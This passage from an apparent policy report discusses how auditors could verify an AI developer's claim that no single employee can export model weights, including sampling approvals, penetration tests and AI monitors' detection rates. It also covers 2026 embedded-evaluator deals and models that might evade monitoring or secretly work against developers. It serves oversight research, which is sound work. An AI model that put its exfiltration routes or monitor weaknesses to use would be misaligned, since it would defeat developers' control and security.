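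The results for individual practices avoid this problem. Twelve practices, excluding the vulnerability check, explained 38% of the variation in open vulnerabilities, far more than in 2022. Zahan and Williams then matched similar packages again for the five most important practices. Four of these, including active maintenance and rules that protect the main version of the code, were associated with fewer vulnerabilities, while code review was associated with more. They suggest, plausibly, that reviewers find flaws that would otherwise stay hidden. But if an increase in known flaws can be a sign of either good or bad security, their number is a poor measure of outcomes.

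Speed of repair gave a less favourable result. In the matched comparison, packages with high scores took about 75 days longer to replace a vulnerable component with a fixed version, against a median of 940 days. Only 15% of the packages had the necessary data. High scores were associated with faster replacement in larger, newer projects with more contributors, but with slower replacement in small, old ones. Zahan and Williams suggest that security practices may be a burden for projects with few people to carry them out.

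These studies are moderate evidence that basic practices help, but their findings don't transfer easily to AI developers. Only 24% of the packages got any marks for code review, and 13% for active maintenance, so the studies largely compare projects that do something with projects that do nothing. Every large AI developer probably reviews code, so a score that only records whether a company does so would put all of them near the top, as on a saturated benchmark.

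### Security technology in hospitals

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) compares American hospitals instead of packages, and uses breaches as its outcome. The researchers wanted to know why breaches kept increasing while companies spent more on security. They suspected that some organisations adopt security only symbolically, to look respectable to regulators and customers, which they compare to a house with a burglar alarm sticker in the window but no alarm. Substantive adopters build security practices into their daily work.

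The researchers followed between 3,998 and 5,882 hospitals a year from 2005 to 2013, roughly 80% of those in the country. For each hospital, they counted how many of a set of security technologies it had, from firewalls and encryption to iris scanners. They also counted 938 publicly announced breaches, with a breach at a hospital group counted once for each member hospital. The number rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006 and fell to 37 in 2007, so a few large groups may account for much of the total.

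Across all the hospitals, those with more security technology had more breaches. Angst and colleagues then used a statistical model to divide the hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over the nine years. The likelihood climbed steeply in the group they labelled symbolic and levelled off after 2006 in the group they labelled substantive. Symbolic hospitals tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or religious, and to belong to smaller hospital systems.

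They concluded that security technology works better in hospitals that adopt it substantively, but the coefficients give only limited support for this. The table shows how one extra technology changed the log odds of a breach (the logarithm of the probability of a breach divided by the probability of no breach). A positive number means more technology went with more breaches.

| Group | Effect in 2005 | Change each year | Implied effect in 2013 |
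|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | +0.38 | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.54, or odds about 1.7 times as high |
| Symbolic | −0.12 (not significant) | +0.06 | +0.36, or odds about 1.4 times as high |

The last column adds eight years of change to the 2005 effect. By 2013, extra technology was associated with more breaches in both groups, and the link was, if anything, stronger in the substantive group. The researchers emphasise that the yearly change was worse in the symbolic group, but the difference of 0.04 has a standard error of roughly 0.03 and could be due to chance. The symbolic group had far more breaches by the end, but the model used breach records to form the groups, so this difference isn't evidence that symbolic adoption causes breaches.

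Nobody visited the hospitals to see whether staff used the technology properly. The labels are therefore an interpretation, and the "symbolic" hospitals may simply have had less money or older computers. The researchers also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters but found the opposite.

The study does give good reason to distrust a count of security products. The average hospital had about one of the technologies in 2005 and more than four in 2012, but the hospitals that bought the most were not the safest. The same caution applies to an AI developer's list of security tools.

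### Paper compliance

Angst and colleagues' idea of symbolic adoption is a serious objection to process scores, even though their data don't prove it. Once customers or regulators rely on a score, companies have a reason to earn it with as little effort as possible. For example, they can appoint a security committee that approves everything. This raises the score without improving protection, just as a developer can tune a model to a benchmark.

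Assessors can make deception harder by asking for evidence that is hard to fake. A company can write a policy on access to the weights in an hour, but forging a year of consistent access logs, approvals and staff interviews takes much more effort and may require several people to lie. Assessors can also choose weeks and teams to examine without announcing them in advance. A company determined to deceive could still succeed, but most companies would find it easier to carry out the practice than to fake it.

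### Breaches that nobody finds

Good monitoring can distort studies of outcomes, as it does comparisons of AI developers' breach records. Suppose a careless company suffers ten intrusions a year and notices 20% of them, while a careful one suffers five and notices 80%. The careless company reports two breaches and the careful one reports four. A researcher using those reports would conclude that the better programme doubles breaches, when it actually halves them. This could explain part of the hospital result, because one of the technologies counted was software for detecting intrusions.

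Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing outcomes that can be detected even if the company isn't alert. A ransomware attack that closes a hospital is hard to miss, and so is a customer database for sale on a criminal forum. Outside scans can also show which of a company's public servers lack important updates. The theft that matters most to an AI developer, the quiet copying of model weights, is the hardest to study because none of these methods would reveal it.

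### Breaches that lead to more security

Companies often buy security after a breach. A survey taken later would find the most security in the companies with the worst history of breaches, even if every purchase helped. The main analysis of the hospitals is open to this objection because it uses each hospital's average number of technologies over all the available years, so technology that a hospital bought in 2012 is used to predict a breach it had in 2006.

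Angst and colleagues checked whether breaches were driving technology purchases by comparing technology in one year with breaches in later years, and breaches in one year with technology in later years. The order made little difference to the results. They took this as a reason to doubt that breaches were driving the purchases, but it could also mean that something else drives both. A prominent hospital with valuable records, for example, might attract more attackers and buy more protection every year.

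Insurers could provide better data, because they ask customers about their security controls before selling a policy and see the claims afterwards. This order makes reverse causation less likely. But customers may exaggerate their controls, claims cover only insured losses, and an insurer that also sells security services would benefit from showing that those services work.

There are too few leading AI developers to settle the question by comparing them. About 2% of the hospitals in the study had a publicly announced breach in a given year. At that rate, twelve developers would together have about one such breach every four years, though their real rate is probably higher.

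A developer could instead run an experiment within the company. It might choose 20 of its 40 engineering teams at random to start a new form of design review six months before the others. Outside testers would then look for flaws in both groups' work without knowing which group had produced it. Random choice would rule out reverse causation, and the same testers would search equally hard in both groups' work. The experiment would measure flaws rather than breaches. It would also work only for practices that teams can adopt separately, so it couldn't test a company-wide control such as the isolation of the network that holds the weights.

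## What evidence should a security audit collect?

Nobody knows how much each security practice reduces the risk of theft, but an auditor can still try to disprove a developer's specific claims about its security. Suppose a developer claims that "no single employee can export the model's weights". The auditor has to decide what the claim means, work out what evidence would disprove it, and look for that evidence in the company's designs, settings, records and daily work.

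### Defining the claim

Most of the words in the claim are open to interpretation. "Employee" might leave out contractors, the cloud provider's staff and AI agents that run under an employee's login. "Weights" might mean only those of the current public model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) calls for developers to count everyone with access to weights, including those of retired models that are still highly capable. "Export" might mean copying the whole file to a laptop, but a thief could also move it in small pieces or copy it first to a less protected company server.

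The word "can" makes the claim very strong. If one employee is able to export the weights, the claim is false even if nobody has ever exported them.

An auditor could test the more precise claim that, during 2026, no employee, contractor or AI agent could move any part of the listed models' weights off the listed servers without a second person's approval. The developer may not be able to support a claim this broad. Delaney and colleagues point out that Anthropic admitted in its February 2026 risk report that it had not yet achieved the security needed to defend against sophisticated insiders. A developer in that position could claim only that an employee acting without expert outside help can't export the weights, and the auditor's conclusion should have the same limit.

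### Design and operating effectiveness

Suppose the developer's main control is a rule that a second person must approve every export. The auditor needs to know whether the rule would work if people followed it (design effectiveness) and whether they did follow it during the audit period (operating effectiveness). Both terms are standard in financial auditing, and *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of public-company auditors, defines them for controls over financial reporting. It also directs auditors to check whether the people who operate a control have the authority and competence to do so properly.

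The rule has a design fault if an engineer can use a second account to approve their own request. It has an operating fault if an administrator switches it off for a weekend, or if approvers agree to every request without reading it. The *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual (FISCAM) 2024 Revision* (2024), from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, lists implementation as a separate item to assess. This is useful because a company can design a good control and never install it.

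An auditor who read only the security policies of the IRS, the US tax agency, might have missed the faults GAO found there. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags New IRS Security Gaps, 21 Fixes Still Outstanding*, the IRS did not regularly review user permissions on key systems and was slow to remove access from employees on administrative leave. It also left some known flaws unfixed for longer than its own policies allowed, even though attackers were already exploiting those flaws.

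The two types of SOC 2 report differ in the same way, since only Type 2 covers whether controls operated effectively. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) covers the platform METR uses to test AI models. The accountants concluded that METR had designed its controls suitably as of 1 August 2025 to meet its security commitments, if the controls operated effectively on that date. They made no finding on whether the controls did. The opinion also depends on Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, having suitable controls of its own, which the accountants did not examine. METR's description of the platform includes a quarterly review of who has access, but a Type 1 report can't show that staff carried out the review each quarter.

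Type 2 reports cover periods of different lengths. The report for ANS (2025), an IT services company, covers the twelve months to July 2025, while the report for ATPI (2025), a business travel company, covers only the three months to February 2025. A quarterly control would operate about four times in twelve months but only once in three, so the shorter report would give little evidence of whether staff carry it out reliably.

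OpenAI has announced a report for January to June 2025 that covers its API and three versions of ChatGPT for organisations. The announcement lists only products, so a customer would have to read the report to learn whether it covers the servers that hold the weights. OpenAI later moved to twelve-month reporting periods and told customers to expect a temporary gap between the old and new periods. It said its controls would continue to operate throughout, but that statement is the only evidence customers have for the gap.

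### Evidence that could refute the claim

For the claim about exporting weights, the auditor needs at least six kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Finding that would refute the claim | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and design record | A route to the weights that needs only one person, such as restoring a backup | Whether engineers built the system as designed |
| Settings of every account with access | An account that can copy the weights alone, or switch off the approval rule | Whether the settings were different last month |
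| Sample of access approvals | A request that the requester approved | Copies that someone made without a request |
| Log of exceptions to the rule | An emergency permission that let one person bypass approval | Exceptions that nobody recorded |
| Authorised attempt to break the rule | A tester with one employee's access gets a copy out | Routes that the tester missed |
| Past incidents | One person removed a copy, even by accident | Copies that nobody noticed |

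The PCAOB ranks four ways an auditor can test a control, from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. It doesn't accept asking people as sufficient on its own. For the approval rule, the weakest test would be to ask the head of security whether it works, and the strongest would be to submit a request without a second approver and see whether the system refuses it.

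To check the design, the auditor can do what accountants call a walkthrough, following a single case from beginning to end with the same documents and systems as staff. For example, the auditor might follow one real request for the weights from the engineer's form to the approval, the transfer and the deletion of the copy. At each step, the auditor asks the people involved what they do and what could go wrong. An engineer might mention that everybody uses a shared administrator account when the approval system is down, a practice that no design document would include.

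The design record should also name who is responsible for keeping the rule up to date. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) used AI developers' public documents to model how a typical developer controls its internal coding agents. The documents described controls such as access limits and sandboxes, but didn't identify who writes and maintains the policies behind them. They also named somebody who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could cut it back. An auditor inside the company can ask who has these duties, since the companies may well have assigned them without publishing the fact.

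Exceptions to security controls can be a problem even when each one is reasonable on its own. An engineer who has to repair a failed server at night may need to work without a second approver. If nobody cancels the permission afterwards, that engineer can still export the weights months later. Carlucci and colleagues think controls could weaken in this way as exceptions accumulate and staff remove alerts that never seem to catch anything. They derived this from a model, not from observing a company, but an auditor could check for it if the developer recorded the number and age of exceptions, as they suggest. The auditor needs the ages because one exception left open for months is more worrying than a dozen that each lasted a day.

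In an authorised attempt to break the rule, a tester uses an ordinary employee's account to try to get the weights out. The company can put a dummy file of the same size behind the same protections, so that a successful attempt doesn't leak the real weights. Delaney and colleagues recommend penetration tests that focus on insiders, including those with help from a foreign intelligence service. One success refutes the claim, but how much a failure shows depends on the tester's skill and time, so the auditor should report both.

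The absence of past thefts is weak evidence of good security, but lesser incidents can be revealing. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report every known violation of security rules, whether or not anyone meant harm. Suppose an engineer once copied the weights to the wrong server by mistake, without a second person's approval. Even if no harm resulted, the incident shows that one person could copy the weights alone, and the developer would have to show what it changed afterwards. Delaney and colleagues add that an auditor should trust written assurances less if a breach occurs despite measures that looked adequate on paper.

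### Sampling the approvals

A developer might approve 800 transfers of weights in a year, for instance to move a model to new servers. Examining all of them closely would take weeks, so an auditor would normally choose some at random. If 5% of approvals broke the rule, the probability that 59 random approvals would include at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^59 = 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

This is the same calculation as for a clean run on a benchmark. It assumes a very large number of approvals. With only 800, the probability is slightly higher, at about 96%. A sample of 59 is much less likely to reveal rarer violations.

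| Share of approvals that break the rule | Chance that 59 approvals include a violation | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

If the auditor finds one violation among the 59, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 8%. Whether that is tolerable depends on the kind of violation. In financial audits, the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working perfectly every time, which is a reasonable standard for an approval that lacks a written reason. But if an engineer approved their own request and the system released the weights, that one case refutes the claim regardless of the other 58.

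The auditor should also draw the sample from the servers' log of transfers and look for the approval behind each one. A sample of approvals would miss any copy of the weights made without asking, because that copy has no approval. A program can check the whole log against the approvals. If the log contains 812 transfers and the company has approvals for only 800, the auditor should ask about the other 12 before examining the sample.

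Random selection is good for estimating how often staff make ordinary mistakes, but it could miss a thief who breaks the rule only once. The auditor can separately examine the transfers that look most suspicious, such as those made at unusual hours or by people who were about to leave the company. These shouldn't count towards the 59, because the formula only works for approvals chosen at random.

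### Checking every account

Sampling doesn't work for account settings. Suppose 2,000 accounts have some access to the servers, and one of them can copy the weights without approval. A random sample of 59 accounts would include that account only about 3% of the time (59/2,000). To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to check 1,900 accounts.

A 5% violation rate among 800 approvals means 40 violations, and finding any one of them would alert the auditor. But among the 2,000 accounts there may be only one exception, which is enough to disprove the claim, so the auditor has to check every account. This may even take less time than reading 59 approvals, since a program can read all the account settings in minutes.

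As an example of sampling in a Type 2 audit, the Cloud Security Alliance describes auditors selecting some of the employees who left during the audit period and confirming that the company removed their access. Sampling is a sensible way to check whether a company generally handles departures well. But a single former employee with a working login to the weight servers could steal the weights, so for those servers the auditor should check everyone who left.

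For a complete check, the auditor should take a full list of accounts directly from the systems, not from a spreadsheet that the security team maintains, and should include the accounts of automated services and AI agents. The auditor should also look for indirect permissions by working out what each account could reach in several steps. For example, an account that can't copy the weights may be able to give itself permission to do so, or reset a colleague's password and then act as the second approver.

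Settings can also change. If an administrator had sole access from March to May, a check in December would miss it. To support a claim about all of 2026, the auditor needs the settings' change history, or copies of the settings from many dates that year.

### Where benchmark results fit

Delaney and colleagues sort evidence about the risks of a developer's internal models into means, motive and opportunity. They apply these categories both to AI systems that misbehave on their own and to human insiders. The table lists some of their evidence on insiders and explains how it relates to the claim.

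| Category | Examples of evidence | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on Cybench and CyberSecEval compared with those of public models; whether the model refuses harmful requests from staff | Could an internal model help an employee do more damage? |
| Motive | Background checks; violations of security rules; number of staff flagged as a concern | Is anyone likely to try? |
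| Opportunity | Number of people with each kind of access; logs; limits on transfers; approval by several people; insider penetration tests | Could an employee succeed? |

The claim is that no single employee can export the weights, so evidence of what each employee is able to do matters most. Background checks may make theft less likely, but the claim is still false if any employee, however trustworthy, can export the weights alone.

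Benchmark scores belong in the "means" category. They can be direct evidence for a claim about a model's behaviour, such as "our coding agent ignores instructions planted in web pages". For the claim about weights, they help determine how strong the protection has to be, because an employee who couldn't find a flaw in the approval software unaided might find one with a model that is good at hacking.

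Carlucci and colleagues treat a mismatch between a model's abilities and its safeguards as a hazard in itself. If a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, they want the developer either to strengthen them or to restrict what the model may do. The mismatch can appear as soon as a developer replaces one model with another, if its monitoring is still tuned to the old one. For example, a tester might fail to export the weights in March with help from a model that solves 20% of a benchmark's exploitation tasks. If staff receive a model in June that solves 80%, the March result is out of date even if the approval rule hasn't changed. The auditor should ask for the attempt to be repeated with the new model, using the same access that it has in daily use.

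A benchmark score can't replace evidence about access, suppliers or incident response, but item-by-item tests can be useful when they test a security control directly. Where a developer uses an AI system to monitor activity, Delaney and colleagues ask what share of known bad behaviour it detects and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of planted attempts at theft and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary sessions. With 10,000 sessions a day, it produces about 100 false alarms. If there is one real attempt that day and staff can examine only 20 alerts, chosen at random, they have about an 18% chance of seeing it (0.9 × 20/101). The auditor therefore also needs to know how many alerts staff examine and, as Carlucci and colleagues suggest, how long they take to intervene.

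### Security cases

A security case is a structured argument that connects all this evidence to the claim. It applies the method of the safety cases that OpenAI now requires for its research jobs with agents. The developer or the auditor divides the claim into smaller statements that together would make it true, and attaches evidence to each. For the claim about weights, the statements might be:

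- The list of servers and backups that hold the weights is complete.
- Every route off those servers requires approval from a second person.
- No single person can give both approvals or change the rule.
- The rule was in force throughout 2026.

The account settings support the statement about approvals by one person, while the transfer log and the sample support the statement about 2026. A reader who doubts the conclusion can check the evidence for the exact statement they disagree with, which an overall security grade wouldn't allow.

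All four statements have to be true, so the auditor can't be more confident in the argument than in its least certain statement. If the auditor is 99% confident in three of them but only 60% confident that the list of backups is complete, the auditor can be at most 60% confident that all four are true, even though the average is about 89%. Auditors can rarely justify such exact figures, but the same reasoning applies to "high" and "low" confidence.

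A long security case can make a weak part hard to notice. If it contains 300 pages of transfer logs and one sentence about backups, the volume of logs may leave a reader with a good impression of the whole case. Two pieces of evidence can also fail together because they depend on the same source. For example, an administrator who can edit both the transfer log and the history of account settings could hide an export and the permission that made it possible.

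An unstated assumption is even harder to find. The argument above depends on the approval software having no flaw that lets someone skip the second approval. That assumption isn't on the list, so nobody has to defend it.

Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer's report should present the strongest arguments against its own conclusions, state how uncertain those conclusions are, and explain why it leaves out any of the recommended evidence. Without an explanation, a reader can't tell whether someone decided against a test or forgot it. As an example, they cite METR's assessment of GPT-5, in which METR stated that the model's limited abilities as an agent made certain sabotage tests unnecessary.

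These rules still depend on a developer being willing to criticise itself. It would be safer to ask someone who didn't write the security case to attack it, starting with the statement that has the least evidence. There is also no standard format yet for a security case that covers a whole company. Brundage and colleagues call for research towards an "organizational safety and security case" that would combine evidence about models, hardware and management.

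### The cost of collecting evidence

Collecting this evidence takes time, and developers can reasonably object that security engineers aren't improving security while they answer an auditor's questions. If an auditor spends half an hour on each approval, 59 approvals take about 30 hours. A sample of 2,995, which would probably reveal a violation rate of 0.1%, would take about 1,500 hours.

The developer can have software block any export that lacks a second approver, which is usually a better way to gain confidence than testing a larger sample. The auditor would then test the block in a few different situations and check who can change the software and whether anyone did. The PCAOB generally considers automated controls less risky than those that depend on a person, if the general controls around the software work.

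Under the PCAOB's standard, how much evidence an auditor needs also depends on the risk. An auditor can spend far less time on a control that protects the office calendar than on one that protects the weights. The standard also lets auditors skip redundant controls, unless redundancy is the aim. That exception matters for AI developers because RAND's SL4 calls for four independent layers of security, and an auditor who tested only one would have no evidence that the other three work.

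The order of the work can also save money, because it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control has failed than that it works. If an auditor checks the account settings first and finds that one engineer can export the weights alone, that refutes the claim, and the developer can fix the problem before paying for the slower tests. Delaney and colleagues would also let developers cite recent results from expensive tests if those results are still valid.

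Even 1,500 hours at, say, $300 an hour would cost $450,000, far less than the nearly $200 million RAND cites for training Gemini Ultra. A smaller developer with a less capable model would find this cost harder to justify, but would also need less protection.

### Audits that reward paperwork

A more serious objection is that audits, like process scores, can reward compliance on paper. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors can easily end up examining what is easiest to read instead of what is most dangerous. A developer with tidy approval forms might then do better than one with stronger protection but disorganized files.

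Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US public-company auditors, a signature on a review provides little or no evidence by itself that the review was effective. The auditor has to look at what the reviewer investigated and concluded. For the approval rule, an expert could decide 20 requests from the information the approver had, and only then look at the approver's decisions.

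If the approvers agreed to all 800 requests, they may have been careless, or every request may have been legitimate. The auditor can find out by having an employee submit a few requests that a careful approver should reject, such as one to copy the weights to a personal laptop. If the approvers agree to those as well, the forms don't show that requests were reviewed carefully, even if every form is complete.

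The same doubt applies to reviews of code that AI agents write, including code for the approval system. An agent usually submits an explanation with its code, and Carlucci and colleagues suspect that even careful reviewers who read the explanation first will tend to confirm it instead of judging the code independently. Their analysis can't show how often this happens, but a developer could test it by planting the same flaw in code with and without an explanation and comparing how often reviewers find it.

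An authorised attempt to export the weights is the evidence that depends least on paperwork, because the quality of the developer's documents doesn't affect whether the tester succeeds. But it shows only how the system performed during the attempt. For the rest of the year, the auditor has to rely on records, preferably ones that the systems write automatically and that nobody with access to the weights can edit.

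## What access, timing and independence does the audit need?

To test a developer's claim about the security of its weights, an auditor needs access inside the company, enough time to watch its controls operate, and freedom to publish a bad result. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. A high level doesn't mean the developer is secure, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its security is very poor.

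### The four levels

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its API, with safety filters on or off; the company's written statements | Private tests for dangerous abilities; some red teaming; interviews with key staff | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the systems' inner workings; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive red teaming; comparing decisions with policy | Early to mid-2026 |
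| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model; any process or decision; internal messages about safety and security | Constant automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; sites and staff at short notice | Several independent teams; physical tests of chips; rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

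The estimates for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing through the API found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion covers one system over a short period. If a bank asked whether a single employee could export the weights, the auditor could do little more than pass on the developer's answer. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't count such work as an audit.

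An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. For example, the auditor might repeat the company's tests of a model's abilities and confirm that staff followed the release procedure. An audit at this level can expose carelessness, selective reporting and basic failures of security controls. It is also the lowest level at which an auditor could do much of the work on the export claim, such as sampling approvals and interviewing the engineers who request them. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody at the company is actively deceiving them. The audit could miss a copy of the weights on a server that the company never mentioned.

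At AAL-3, the auditor can examine everything the company does unless there is an agreed reason to exclude it. The auditor could then conclude that there were no secret training runs above a certain size. That conclusion requires compute accounting, which means tracking how the company uses its computing power. Suppose a developer's 10,000 chips could provide 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days, and its records account for 20.5 million. The missing 1.1 million would be enough to run 1,000 chips for about 46 days. Idle or broken chips might explain the gap, but the auditor would have to check.

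AAL-4 is for cases in which the auditor can't assume good faith and the company may have a lot of money and a strong motive to cheat. One use Brundage and colleagues have in mind is verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. Even at this level, some unknown methods of evasion could still succeed.

They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Those levels would suit a bank that mainly worries about a careless supplier, but not a government that suspects a developer of hiding something, because even AAL-2 can't rule out sustained concealment.

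### Findings that expire

An audit of the export rule can become outdated overnight if an engineer sets up a new backup server. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and which changes would invalidate it. For the export claim, the conditions might include the list of servers that hold the weights, the version of the approval software, and how good the models available to staff are at hacking. If any of these changes materially, the finding is suspended until someone reviews it. An expiry date is a useful fallback because it covers changes that nobody reported.

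Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but there is no agreement on how large an improvement in a model should trigger a new review. A strict rule could be useless. If a developer changes its settings 50 times a day and each change suspends the certificate, the certificate will almost never be valid.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things more often the faster they change. They would examine governance, safety culture, incident response and the general state of security once or twice a year. New training runs, releases and serious incidents would trigger separate reviews. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, including how the API behaves and how the product is configured.

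Different parts of security need checking at different intervals, though, because a threat model may stay sound for a year while permissions to reach the weights can change in a minute. Suppose an administrator leaves a route to the weights open for 10 days. An inspection of current settings every 90 days, on a date unrelated to the mistake, has only an 11% chance (10/90) of falling within those 10 days. The history of the settings might reveal the mistake later, but by then a thief could have the weights. Account permissions, network routes and the approval software therefore need automatic checks at least daily.

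Automation is much less useful for judging people. A program can record that somebody opened an alert within three minutes, but not whether that person understood it. The auditor needs surprise drills and interviews to find that out, and these can be months apart. If the auditor relies on constant monitoring by the developer's own system, that system also needs auditing, because someone could filter the data before the auditor receives it. Even at AAL-3, the auditor has to assume that the monitoring works as intended.

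### Outsiders inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, after that summer's incidents, the leading developers began promising deeper access. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they have access comparable to an employee's, so they can follow a model through training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its commitments.

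Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work inside the company. They had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everything it runs. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the timeline of the attack supports the argument.

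When METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it gave another reason why evaluators need deep access to internal systems. If a later model misbehaves less, it may have improved or learned to evade the monitoring, and METR considers it impossible to tell which with traditional tests before release.

METR had already tried a wider arrangement in a four-week pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR could tell readers of the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

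METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, on a pilot inside OpenAI, separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Each sent one researcher. CNA reports that the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but were escorted on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

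OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, from which OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier work, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what had been removed, though they said they expected more openness in future. The review covered the monitoring system only as it stood on or before 21 July, three months before the summary was published, and OpenAI was expanding the system during the review.

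The pilot doesn't fit neatly into one assurance level because its length was typical of AAL-1, but its access to internal code went beyond what AAL-1 requires. Three weeks is enough time for two people to learn a lot about one monitoring system, but not about a whole company.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results.

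| Assessor | Main task | Length and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its tests and monitors missed | A broader test of monitoring is planned, but the parties haven't agreed its scope |
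| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analysing the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

Apollo's publication terms are better than the summer pilot's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

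Information from employees is harder to publish. Apollo needs either formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. For example, if an engineer mentioned that colleagues share an administrator account during outages, Apollo could report this if it found the account in the logs. Otherwise, readers might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and that this limited the conclusions.

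Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but several researchers said the agreements fell short of it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

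OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro quotes the company's list, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees.

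Someone who studies a training run may see more of that run than most employees do, yet hear none of the informal talk about which safeguards people bypass. The training data matters more for a narrow technical question, but an auditor of the whole company also needs to hear that talk.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each assessor. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. It contrasts these arrangements with METR's view in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

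The choice of topics limits what the assessments can show about OpenAI's security more than the missing Slack access does. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors will mostly study how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. None has the job of finding out who can copy the weights, how OpenAI vets suppliers, or whether former employees lose their access. Even if all four reported excellent results, the bank would still need other evidence about those controls.

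### Accenture's role at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 18 September that Accenture, a consulting company, would be its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, assessing whether models behave as intended, and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The arrangement isn't exclusive, and many details were undecided when Anthropic announced it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

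Anthropic's description covers more than OpenAI's assignments because it includes how the company operates and whether it keeps its commitments. If Accenture does get an employee's access for years, the arrangement could come to resemble AAL-3 in length and depth. But it could not meet AAL-3's standard of independence, which requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

### Who pays the auditor

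Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. It says this is because the need is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. This defence is reasonable for a temporary arrangement, since no such fund exists and Anthropic would have no embedded evaluator while it waited for one.

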